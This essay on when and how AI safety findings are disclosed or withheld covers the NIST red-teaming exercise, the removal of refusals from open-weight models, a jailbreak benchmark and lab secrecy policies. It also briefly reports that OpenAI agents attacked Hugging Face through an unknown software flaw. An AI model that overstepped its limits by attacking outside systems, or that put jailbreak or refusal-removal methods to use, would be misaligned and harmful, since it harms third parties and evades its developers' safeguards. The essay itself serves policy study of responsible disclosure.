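No patch could have solved the problem, because similar models and data were already available to others. The article instead recommended measures such as controlled access to models and better ethics training. It warned a field that had hardly considered misuse, but it also told everyone else that the idea worked, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. No one has measured either effect well.

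The other case involved a repairable flaw in the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for anything dangerous. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in a project led by Microsoft, reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some of this software failed to recognise. The researchers did not make the redesigned proteins, so they did not establish how many would still be harmful.

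Microsoft's team shared its findings with the makers of the screening software, along with government and biosecurity experts, long before it told the public. Makers updated their software, and the team published in October 2025, about two years after the project began. After the updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs the researchers considered most likely to work. The team withheld the most sensitive data and code from the article and arranged for a biosecurity organisation to decide who could see them.

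This is probably the best example of coordinated disclosure in AI and biology so far. But after the repair, about 3% of the most likely designs still got through screening, and the repair has no effect at a company that doesn't screen its orders. The process also depended on having only a few makers to warn.

### Models with refusals removed

After interpretability research on how models represent refusal internally, people published many open-weight models with their refusals removed. The timing alone doesn't show that the research caused this, since people had already been removing refusals by retraining models. Some of them probably switched to a new method and would otherwise have kept retraining.

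The number of these models would be a poor measure of the harm, because people often publish the same altered model in several sizes and file formats, and many users want one for fiction, research or frank conversation. Estimating the effect of the research would require comparing how quickly such models appeared before and after it, finding out which method their makers used, and checking whether the altered models helped anyone do something harmful. The research also gave developers a clearer view of how shallow refusal training can be, a benefit that is equally hard to measure.

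### An unpublished government exercise

Withholding a finding can also do harm. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, based on WIRED's reporting, describes a two-day exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, organised it with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. About 40 researchers tested several systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards.

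The number is less informative than it sounds. Two slightly different requests might count as one method or two, and a method that yields a rude answer matters less than one that yields help with a serious crime. The researchers were testing both the products and NIST's own framework for assessing AI risks, which they used in the tests. They found that some of the framework's categories were too vague to be useful.

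The organisers completed a report but never published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected resistance to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had also been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the political explanation comes from anonymous accounts.

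There was a legitimate reason to keep part of the report private, since a list of 139 working methods could help people misuse the systems. That reason does not apply to the criticism of the framework, which would have given attackers little and could have helped organisations improve their own tests. The organisers could have removed the methods and published the rest. Representatives of the companies attended the exercise, so the makers of the tested systems may have learned enough to repair them, but developers who were not there did not have that opportunity.

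In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI plan called for similar tests. If agencies repeat the exercise without the earlier report, they may spend money rediscovering the same weaknesses and use the same vague categories.

### Safety research that stays inside companies

AI companies also keep some of their safety research private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, collects public statements and conversations with current and former staff. Its author is confident that some research goes unpublished but much less sure why, and calls parts of the post speculative.

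Accounts from OpenAI differ on how much safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of its safety work was unpublished and that the company should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI had published most of its research relevant to human extinction, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said that he had met resistance to research that drew attention to such risks. These statements could all be true, since French-Owen was mainly describing work on more immediate problems such as abuse and self-harm. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that it was much harder to publish work on a problem without also offering a solution.

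Researchers at Google DeepMind face a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and have to convince several colleagues before publishing, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in the post. Former staff said the company had become cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. Two Anthropic researchers said staff were generally free to publish, even at some commercial cost, but did not publish everything because writing papers takes time.

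A company might withhold safety research for several reasons, and they have different implications:

- Misuse: the work might help attackers, for example by revealing a method that still gets past the safeguards of a public model.
- Competition: a company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready for strict rules before its rivals are.
- Reputation: publishing an unsolved problem looks bad, and publishing a solution that the company considers too expensive to use looks worse.
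- Time: the work may be a small improvement that nobody wants to spend weeks writing up.

Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable, so a company that withholds it can be protecting the public, its own lead or both. If misuse is the main concern, the company should be willing to warn other affected developers privately, publish a summary without the dangerous details, and release more once the weakness has been repaired. Whether it takes these steps is some evidence of its motive, because they would not help it keep an advantage or avoid embarrassment.

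Withholding work can cause a lot of harm when that work is a better safeguard. Suppose a rival's assistant adds 120 units of expected harm a year, as in the earlier example with weaker safeguards, and an unpublished technique would reduce this to 20. A six-month embargo would then allow 50 more units of harm for each rival that would have adopted the technique immediately. The added harm would be smaller if rivals needed months to adopt the technique or had already invented something similar, though in the second case they would have wasted effort repeating the work.

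In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the driverless car industry said that companies were reluctant to share crash data because they regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. Crash data would be of little use to criminals, so fear of misuse doesn't explain the secrecy. This makes it more plausible that AI companies also withhold safety findings for commercial reasons, but it doesn't show how much AI research is affected.

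The forum post mentions one possible benefit of this secrecy. If companies cannot borrow each other's safety research, each has to employ people who understand the subject and may apply its own methods more carefully. This benefit seems small compared with the harm of letting a known weakness persist, and companies could get it in other ways, such as by repeating published work before relying on it.

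### What nobody can observe

People notice a published finding most easily when it leads to harm. Suppose researchers publish 100 findings, of which 5 make attacks possible and 20 lead to repairs that prevent attacks. Journalists can report the 5 attacks. The 20 that prevented attacks look the same as the other 75, after which nothing happened. Withholding has a similar problem, since a secret that stopped a criminal looks the same as one that no criminal would have used.

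The known cases of withholding are also unusual, because somebody had to reveal them. People are more likely to tell a journalist about a report they think politicians buried than about one everybody agreed to keep private for good reasons, so the known cases may make secrecy look worse than it usually is. But a company that successfully hides an embarrassing result leaves no case to examine, so nobody can be sure whether the known cases make secrecy look worse or better overall.

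The software studies reduce these problems by comparing hundreds of flaws under different policies, although they too miss flaws that nobody published. They show that publication does both harm and good, because attacks and repairs both come sooner, but they can't show which effect would be larger for an AI model. The GPT-2 and biology cases show that delay, private warnings and partial publication are practical, but not how much harm these measures prevented.

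AI developers could collect better evidence. For each weakness in a hosted model, a company could record when it received the report, when it had a fix ready, when the weakness became public and when the first misuse appeared in its logs. With enough of these records from several companies, researchers could make the kind of comparison that Mitra and Ransbotham made for software. This evidence would still be missing for open-weight models, because nobody has logs of what people do with private copies.

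## How is it decided what to release, to whom and when?

The teams behind GPT-2 and the DNA-screening repair chose a course between publishing everything at once and keeping everything secret. They decided separately what to release, who would get it, when, and in what form. Someone with a safety finding can also make these choices differently for each part of it, for example by sending the details to the developer today and a one-page summary to everyone else next month.

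### One finding in five stages

Imagine that a university researcher discovers that an AI assistant's safeguards against biological misuse fail for a whole class of requests. The developer runs the assistant on its own computers. The researcher suspects that two rivals' assistants have the same weakness, and so does an open-weight model. She might release her finding in stages (the dates are invented):

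| Time | Audience | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The assistant's developer | Everything, including the requests that got through | Encrypted report |
| Day 5 | The two rivals and a government testing institute | The kind of safeguard that fails, and a way to check for the weakness | Private warning |
| Day 30 | Two independent experts | Everything, plus the developer's repair | Supervised access |
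| Day 45 | The public | Which safeguard failed, how badly, whether it now works, and what remains private | Short summary |
| Day 365 | Other researchers | The method, if the repair has held | Research paper |

The developer needs the actual requests to test a repair. The rivals need only enough to find out whether they have the same problem. The experts are included to check that the repair works, because the public summary would otherwise rely on the developer's word. A hospital that used the assistant in the meantime would want to know that a safeguard had failed and for how long, but would not need the requests.

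The last stage won't work for the open-weight model, because old copies will still have the weakness after a year. The researcher could still publish the summary, but she might have to keep the method private until hardly anyone has a reason to use that model.

### Evidence and the means to reproduce a danger

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct for safety researchers that separates the evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing a danger. Navaie compares this with the pharmaceutical industry, where companies publish their trial plans and the side effects they find, but not how to manufacture the drug. An AI company could similarly publish how many attacks it tried, how it scored them and how often they succeeded, without publishing the attacks.

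The code has a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

- L0, public: the researchers release their code, their data where the law allows, their results and a summary of what they are unsure about.
- L1, public with redactions: they remove dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and record why.
- L2, controlled access: they let vetted outsiders examine the sensitive material under agreed terms.
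- L3, delayed release: they announce now that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or protections exist.

The imaginary finding uses three of these levels, with the summary at L1, the experts' access at L2 and the delayed paper at L3. The levels are less of a ranking than the name suggests, since L1 limits the content, L2 the audience and L3 the timing. A researcher who picked only one level could easily overlook an option available at the others.

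Evidence is also harder to separate from method in AI than in medicine. The results of a drug trial reveal little about how to make the drug, but a skilled attacker who learns that a safeguard fails for a certain class of requests may be able to work out how to exploit the failure. The public evidence for such a finding has to be vaguer, which makes it less convincing.

Navaie also specifies that a committee decides on each restriction, and that it includes the study's lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. A company can use its own safety team in place of the outside expert if the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims used to justify releasing a model, the committee must be a standing body that keeps minutes.

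The committee must record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether a milder restriction would be enough, which level applies, and when it will reconsider. Any missing item is a reason to reject the restriction, so the burden of proof is on the people who want to withhold something. Members sign a public log entry that lists the categories of withheld material and the date of the next review. Anyone can contest the restriction, and a second committee then examines it. At least half of the second committee's members took no part in the first decision.

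Navaie wants people to treat this proposal as unproven until somebody has tried it. His evidence that the field needs outside checks is suggestive but thin. None of the ten alignment papers he examined cited an independent test of its main claim, but with so small a sample, the true share of papers with such a test could be as high as about 28%. He was also the only person who classified the papers.

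### Publishing a benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, faced these choices in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium tested eight open-weight models with 264 hazardous requests, first as written and then altered to get around the models' safeguards. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19%.

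A benchmark differs from a report of a single flaw because it publicly compares several products. Because the models were open-weight, waiting for a fix would not have helped much either. MLCommons instead divided its results by how much detail they contained:

| Published | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade, and how much worse it did under attack | Each model's results for particular harms or types of attack |
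| Results for each harm and type of attack, pooled across all models | The specific attacks, the altered requests and the code |
| The scoring rules and the automated grader's error rates | The models, instructions and cut-off scores that make up the grader |

Pooling results across models lets readers see that safeguards against a particular harm are weak without showing attackers which model to choose. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the withheld evidence under controlled conditions.

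MLCommons's second reason for keeping the requests private was that developers could otherwise train their models on them, which would raise scores without making the models any safer. This reason would apply even to harmless requests. It disappears once the requests are no longer in use, though misuse may remain a danger for much longer.

For each type of harm, MLCommons considered the worst realistic outcome and treated every decision to publish as irreversible. It asked whether the material had lawful uses, how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether they lacked information or physical resources. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it does not expect ever to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. It was equally cautious about child sexual exploitation, but it expects to publish results for each model in future because child-safety experts advised that these would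 help organisations that respond to this abuse.

MLCommons still withheld those results this time because they were not accurate enough. It had adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish sensitive results about a particular model only with a margin of error. The benchmark has 24 original requests for each type of harm. If a model answered 6 of 24 unrelated requests unsafely, its true rate of unsafe answers could plausibly be between about 12% and 45%, even if the grader made no mistakes. The actual grader makes more mistakes than MLCommons considers acceptable.

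Accuracy is a good reason to delay publishing safety results, because a wrong result could unfairly damage one company or send customers to a more dangerous product. But it could also become an excuse for delay, since a company can always ask for more tests. MLCommons reduces that risk by specifying what has to improve before it publishes.

The makers of the tested models could block publication of the results only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. However, MLCommons showed preliminary results to members of its working group, and people from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind co-authored the benchmark. These people know how such systems work, but their employers sell or publish AI models, so the outside audits matter.

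### Assessing the hazard before the research

Some findings are so dangerous that it would be better not to produce them. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts the assessment before the research begins. The framework was written for a biosecurity centre at RAND, a US research organisation.

When researchers propose a project, they fill in a short form, which usually takes less than half an hour. If the project goes ahead, they complete a longer one within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. They fill in both again before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected. Researchers also use the forms to describe what the public would lose if the work did not happen or the results stayed private.

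The researchers then score the likelihood of misuse and its consequences from 1 to 5. A grid of five rows and five columns turns the two scores into one of four recommendations:

1. Proceed without restrictions.
2. Do the research, but publish it without hazardous parts such as methods or data.
3. Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them.
4. Do not do the research.

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, gets the second recommendation.

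A grid like this is quick and makes decisions more consistent, but it is crude where the danger is greatest. Atanda and colleagues point out that probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can fall into the same category, so two projects with equally severe potential harms can get the same score even though the expected harm of one is 100 times greater. They recommend calculating expected harm directly for unlikely but very severe events. Many of the worst fears about AI concern such events, so an AI laboratory that used the grid would often need to do this calculation as well.

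The organisation's leaders make the final decision. They can convene a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises them. Atanda and colleagues suggest keeping internal records of decisions and perhaps publishing anonymised summaries. This gives outsiders much less to challenge than Navaie's signed public log does.

### Policies inside AI laboratories

Several AI safety organisations wrote their first secrecy rules because they worried that their research would help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Under this rule, even a harmless finding stays secret if nobody gets round to discussing its release.

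Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classified each of the London company's projects as secret (only named people may know), private (only certain groups may know) or public. Connor Leahy, who as a student had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, led the company at the time. Every secret project had a list of the people who knew about it, and Leahy, as coordinator, had access to all the lists.

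The company explained its caution with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each employee's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Dividing the secrets among small groups reduces the number of people who can leak each one.

Conjecture made secrecy much easier to start than to end. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. But a project could move from private to public only if every member agreed, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This rule protects against the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides, but it also lets one overcautious member permanently block a useful publication.

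Anthropic has described a less rigid approach to research papers. It treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI development, and sends difficult cases to formal review. A case-by-case policy can account for details that a general rule would miss, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has applied it consistently.

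According to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Anthropic commits to publishing reports on the risks of its models with as few redactions as possible and gives external reviewers private versions. Even so, key sections of the risk report on Mythos Preview remain redacted. OpenAI describes its tests for severe risks in system cards and has used government institutes in the US and UK as outside evaluators. These evaluators can correct a company's mistakes before release, but readers still depend on the company's account of any evidence it leaves out. Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes strategic papers, but only for six months.

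The formal schemes differ most in what happens when somebody disagrees:

| Scheme | Who decides | What outsiders learn about a restriction | How someone can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | The project's members and the coordinator | Ideally not even that the project exists | Persuade every member and most of the trusted outsiders |
| Atanda and colleagues | The organisation's leaders | Perhaps an anonymised summary | Ask the leaders to reconsider |
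| Maple and colleagues | MLCommons, after consulting members and experts | The kinds of material withheld, and why | Have authorised auditors check the evidence |
| Navaie | A committee with outside members | A signed log entry with a review date | Ask for a second committee |

Conjecture's approach conflicts with Navaie's. Attackers can learn from a public log that there is something worth finding, which is one reason Conjecture hid even the number of its secret projects. But outsiders cannot contest a restriction they have never heard of. Most findings about AI safeguards concern problems that attackers already know to look for, so a reasonable compromise would be to log most restrictions publicly and show the rest only to an outside reviewer.

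### Flaws in other people's software

Mythos Preview found flaws in software that other organisations maintain, so Anthropic depended on them to fix the flaws. Anthropic privately reported flaws to organisations that did not have access to the model, and did not publish the technical details of unpatched flaws because attackers could have used them.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to produce a patch. In 2025, OpenAI adopted a policy that sets no fixed timetable by default for flaws it finds in other companies' products. A deadline puts more pressure on a slow company, but it is harder on a volunteer who has received more reports than one person can handle.

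AI makes that second problem much more common. Suppose a model finds 2,000 flaws in a collection of free software, and the model's developer reports them all on the same day. If the volunteer maintainers can repair 100 a week, they will have repaired about 1,300 after 90 days. Publishing the other 700 then would penalize the maintainers because someone else's model found flaws faster than they could repair them. The developer could instead report the most serious flaws first and spread out the rest, checking each one beforehand so that the maintainers do not waste time on false alarms.

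Holding back the details makes it harder for others to confirm that the flaws exist. One remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the report that does not reveal its contents. When the finder later releases the report, anyone can compute the code again and check whether it matches. Navaie similarly recommends hashes for research files, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed between publication and an audit.

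### Reports of misuse

Companies also have to decide what to publish about people who misuse their models. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic released *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page report on activity it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, conventional weapons, biology, fraud and attempts to copy Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it published the report because it had a duty to disclose malicious use, and it hoped other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own systems.

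Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, writes that Anthropic left the names of scientists and institutions in its biology cases out of the report, because exposure could jeopardise legitimate research. One user, affiliated with a military research institute, had asked Claude for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Similar work could contribute to a vaccine, so a public accusation might ruin an innocent scientist. Anthropic did give its findings to governments, which can investigate privately.

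Anthropic was more willing to name competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that the company's report names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying Claude. A fair argument for this difference is that a large company can defend itself in public better than a single scientist can. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in discrediting its rivals that it doesn't have in discrediting virologists. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic promises to identify who is behind an operation "where the evidence allows", but readers would need to see more of that evidence to judge whether the company applies the same standard to everyone.

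The report does contain some operational material. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) mentions snippets of malicious code and of the prompts people used. Such extracts help other companies search their records for the same activity, but may also give imitators ideas. The report has about 10 pages on biology and 37 on cyber operations, which would be consistent with greater caution about biology, although Anthropic may simply have had fewer biology cases to describe.

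Some of the cases were up to nine months old when the public heard about them. The delay was probably less harmful than it sounds, because Anthropic also shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considered this appropriate. Salon pointed out that the report came out days after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at how the company was developing AI. A report of this length must have taken much longer than that to write, so the resignation can hardly have prompted it, though it could have affected the release date.

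Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, so they show what some people have tried but not how often. A separate analysis gives a better idea of frequency. In it, Anthropic used a standard list of attackers' techniques to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Statistics like these reveal trends and give an imitator little to copy. Neither the cases nor the statistics include anyone the company failed to catch.

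Other companies publish similar reports. In the same week, Google described an attempt to get its Gemini model to produce a guide to making biological weapons, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). The article notes that firms use these reports to show that they detect and stop misuse. That gives them a reason to prefer publishing cases in which their safeguards worked.

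### Reports of a company's own accidents

A company has more reason to be selective about what it publishes when its own systems have caused the harm. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published separate reports, so readers could compare the company's explanation with those of two outside organisations. METR, for instance, drew its own conclusion about what the agents had been trying to do.

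Outside investigators of such an incident still depend on the developer for most of the records. If the developer gave them only some of the agents' messages, an honest investigation could miss the most important ones. A useful report therefore states what the investigators could see, what they asked for and did not get, and whether the developer could change the text before publication. Navaie similarly wants researchers to disclose any access to models or data that others would not have.

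There are good reasons to leave some information out of an accident report. The agents had used a previously unknown software flaw, so publishing its details before users had a fix would have exposed them to further attacks. There are also good reasons to withhold passwords and the victim's private data. None of these reasons would justify hiding the time at which the developer noticed the attack, the number of agents that took part or which safeguard was missing.

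### Warning competitors

A weakness in one company's model often exists in others too, so the imaginary researcher warned two rivals on the fifth day. Companies can also warn each other directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced a voluntary agreement to share safety information in March 2025, but very few details of how the sharing works are public. OpenAI and Anthropic went further that year and tested each other's models.

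Companies worry that cooperation could break competition law. Felstead argues that this fear, even when unfounded, may prevent useful cooperation, and he wants the US government to issue guidance or create legal exemptions. The legal risk depends on what the companies do. They can warn each other that a certain kind of filter is failing without mentioning prices, customers or release dates. An agreement to delay new models until the filter works is harder to defend, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they sell.

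Developers outside the forum may never get the warning. An independent body could pass reports to more developers without naming the company that sent them. Companies might then be more willing to report, since they would not have to tell a rival where their product is weak.

### Protection for outside researchers

Researchers outside a company often have to break its terms of use to test whether its safeguards work. The company may then ban their accounts or threaten to sue, and it has more reason to do so if the finding is embarrassing. Employees can also lose their jobs for disclosing information. Conjecture, for example, asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and dismissed anyone who leaked deliberately, though it promised not to fire people for raising concerns in good faith unless they had shared something particularly dangerous.

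Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase a severe risk.

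The promise mainly applies to evaluators the company has given access to, so it may not cover someone who tests a model uninvited. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not outside testers.

Atanda and colleagues cite a broader solution from biology, a proposal by Snyder and others for a "just culture" in which an independent authority would let people report incidents without punishment and reserve penalties for more serious misconduct. Such an authority could also give AI researchers somewhere to take a finding that the developer had ignored.

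### What the law lets companies leave out

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may remove information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

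Under the EU code, signatories give the full documents to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce severe risks. They can remove from the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information. The European regulator therefore sees more than the public from the start, whereas in California the public version comes first and the full text is available for a later investigation.

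Both systems allow redaction to protect commercial secrets but not to avoid embarrassment, and it can be hard to tell which is the real reason. Suppose a company's filter misses 12% of dangerous requests. The company might argue that competitors could use this figure to work out how much it spends on safety. A regulator with the full text could judge whether that was plausible, but the public would see only a blank and the words "trade secret". California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but neither system gives ordinary readers a procedure for contesting a redaction.

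SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, and the office can act on dangers that would be unwise to announce. But customers may not learn of an accident unless the company or the state decides to tell them.

### When embarrassment passes for a hazard

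The main objection to all these schemes is that a company can call an embarrassing finding dangerous, and outsiders cannot easily dispute that without seeing the finding. Conjecture's policy explicitly excluded threats to its reputation as a reason for withholding findings, but the people applying that rule had their own reputations at stake.

Written reasons for withholding a finding are most useful if a company has to give them separately for each part. For example, "security" could have been given as the only reason for withholding the whole unpublished report on the Arlington exercise, although it applied only to the methods for getting around safeguards.

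Outside reviewers can check whether a company's reasons are true. But the company may choose friendly reviewers or stop hiring those who disagree with it, so somebody else should ideally appoint them. Each reviewer is also one more person who could leak the finding. By Conjecture's method, three reviewers who are each 99% reliable would all keep the secret about 97% of the time, and three who are each 90% reliable would do so only about 73% of the time. A few carefully chosen reviewers therefore add little risk, but a large committee could add a lot.

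Expiry dates stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect, but their effect depends largely on what happens if nobody acts by the date. Navaie requires a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction, but a busy committee could meet that requirement by renewing the restriction every year. A stricter rule would release the material automatically unless the committee gave new reasons for keeping it private. This rule would be too risky for a method of making a biological weapon, but suitable for a failure rate or an account of an accident.

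If only one company adopted these checks, it would bear the cost and reveal its failures while its rivals kept quiet about theirs. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences and public buyers require the checks, so that companies would have to meet the same standard to publish a paper or win a contract. Navaie also suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for independent attempts to refute important claims.

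Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, let researchers withhold dangerous evidence but limit what they can claim from it. If reviewers could examine the evidence in confidence, the paper could make a strong but qualified claim. If nobody outside the company could examine it, the paper could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Reviewers could also reject a request for confidentiality if the material was not sensitive enough to need it.

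Under this rule, a company that hid an embarrassing result could not use it as evidence of safety. The rule would sometimes be hard on an honest developer whose tests are too dangerous to show anyone, but readers cannot tell that developer from a dishonest one. The rule's reach is limited because a company can still make the same claim in a system card on its own website after a conference refuses its paper.
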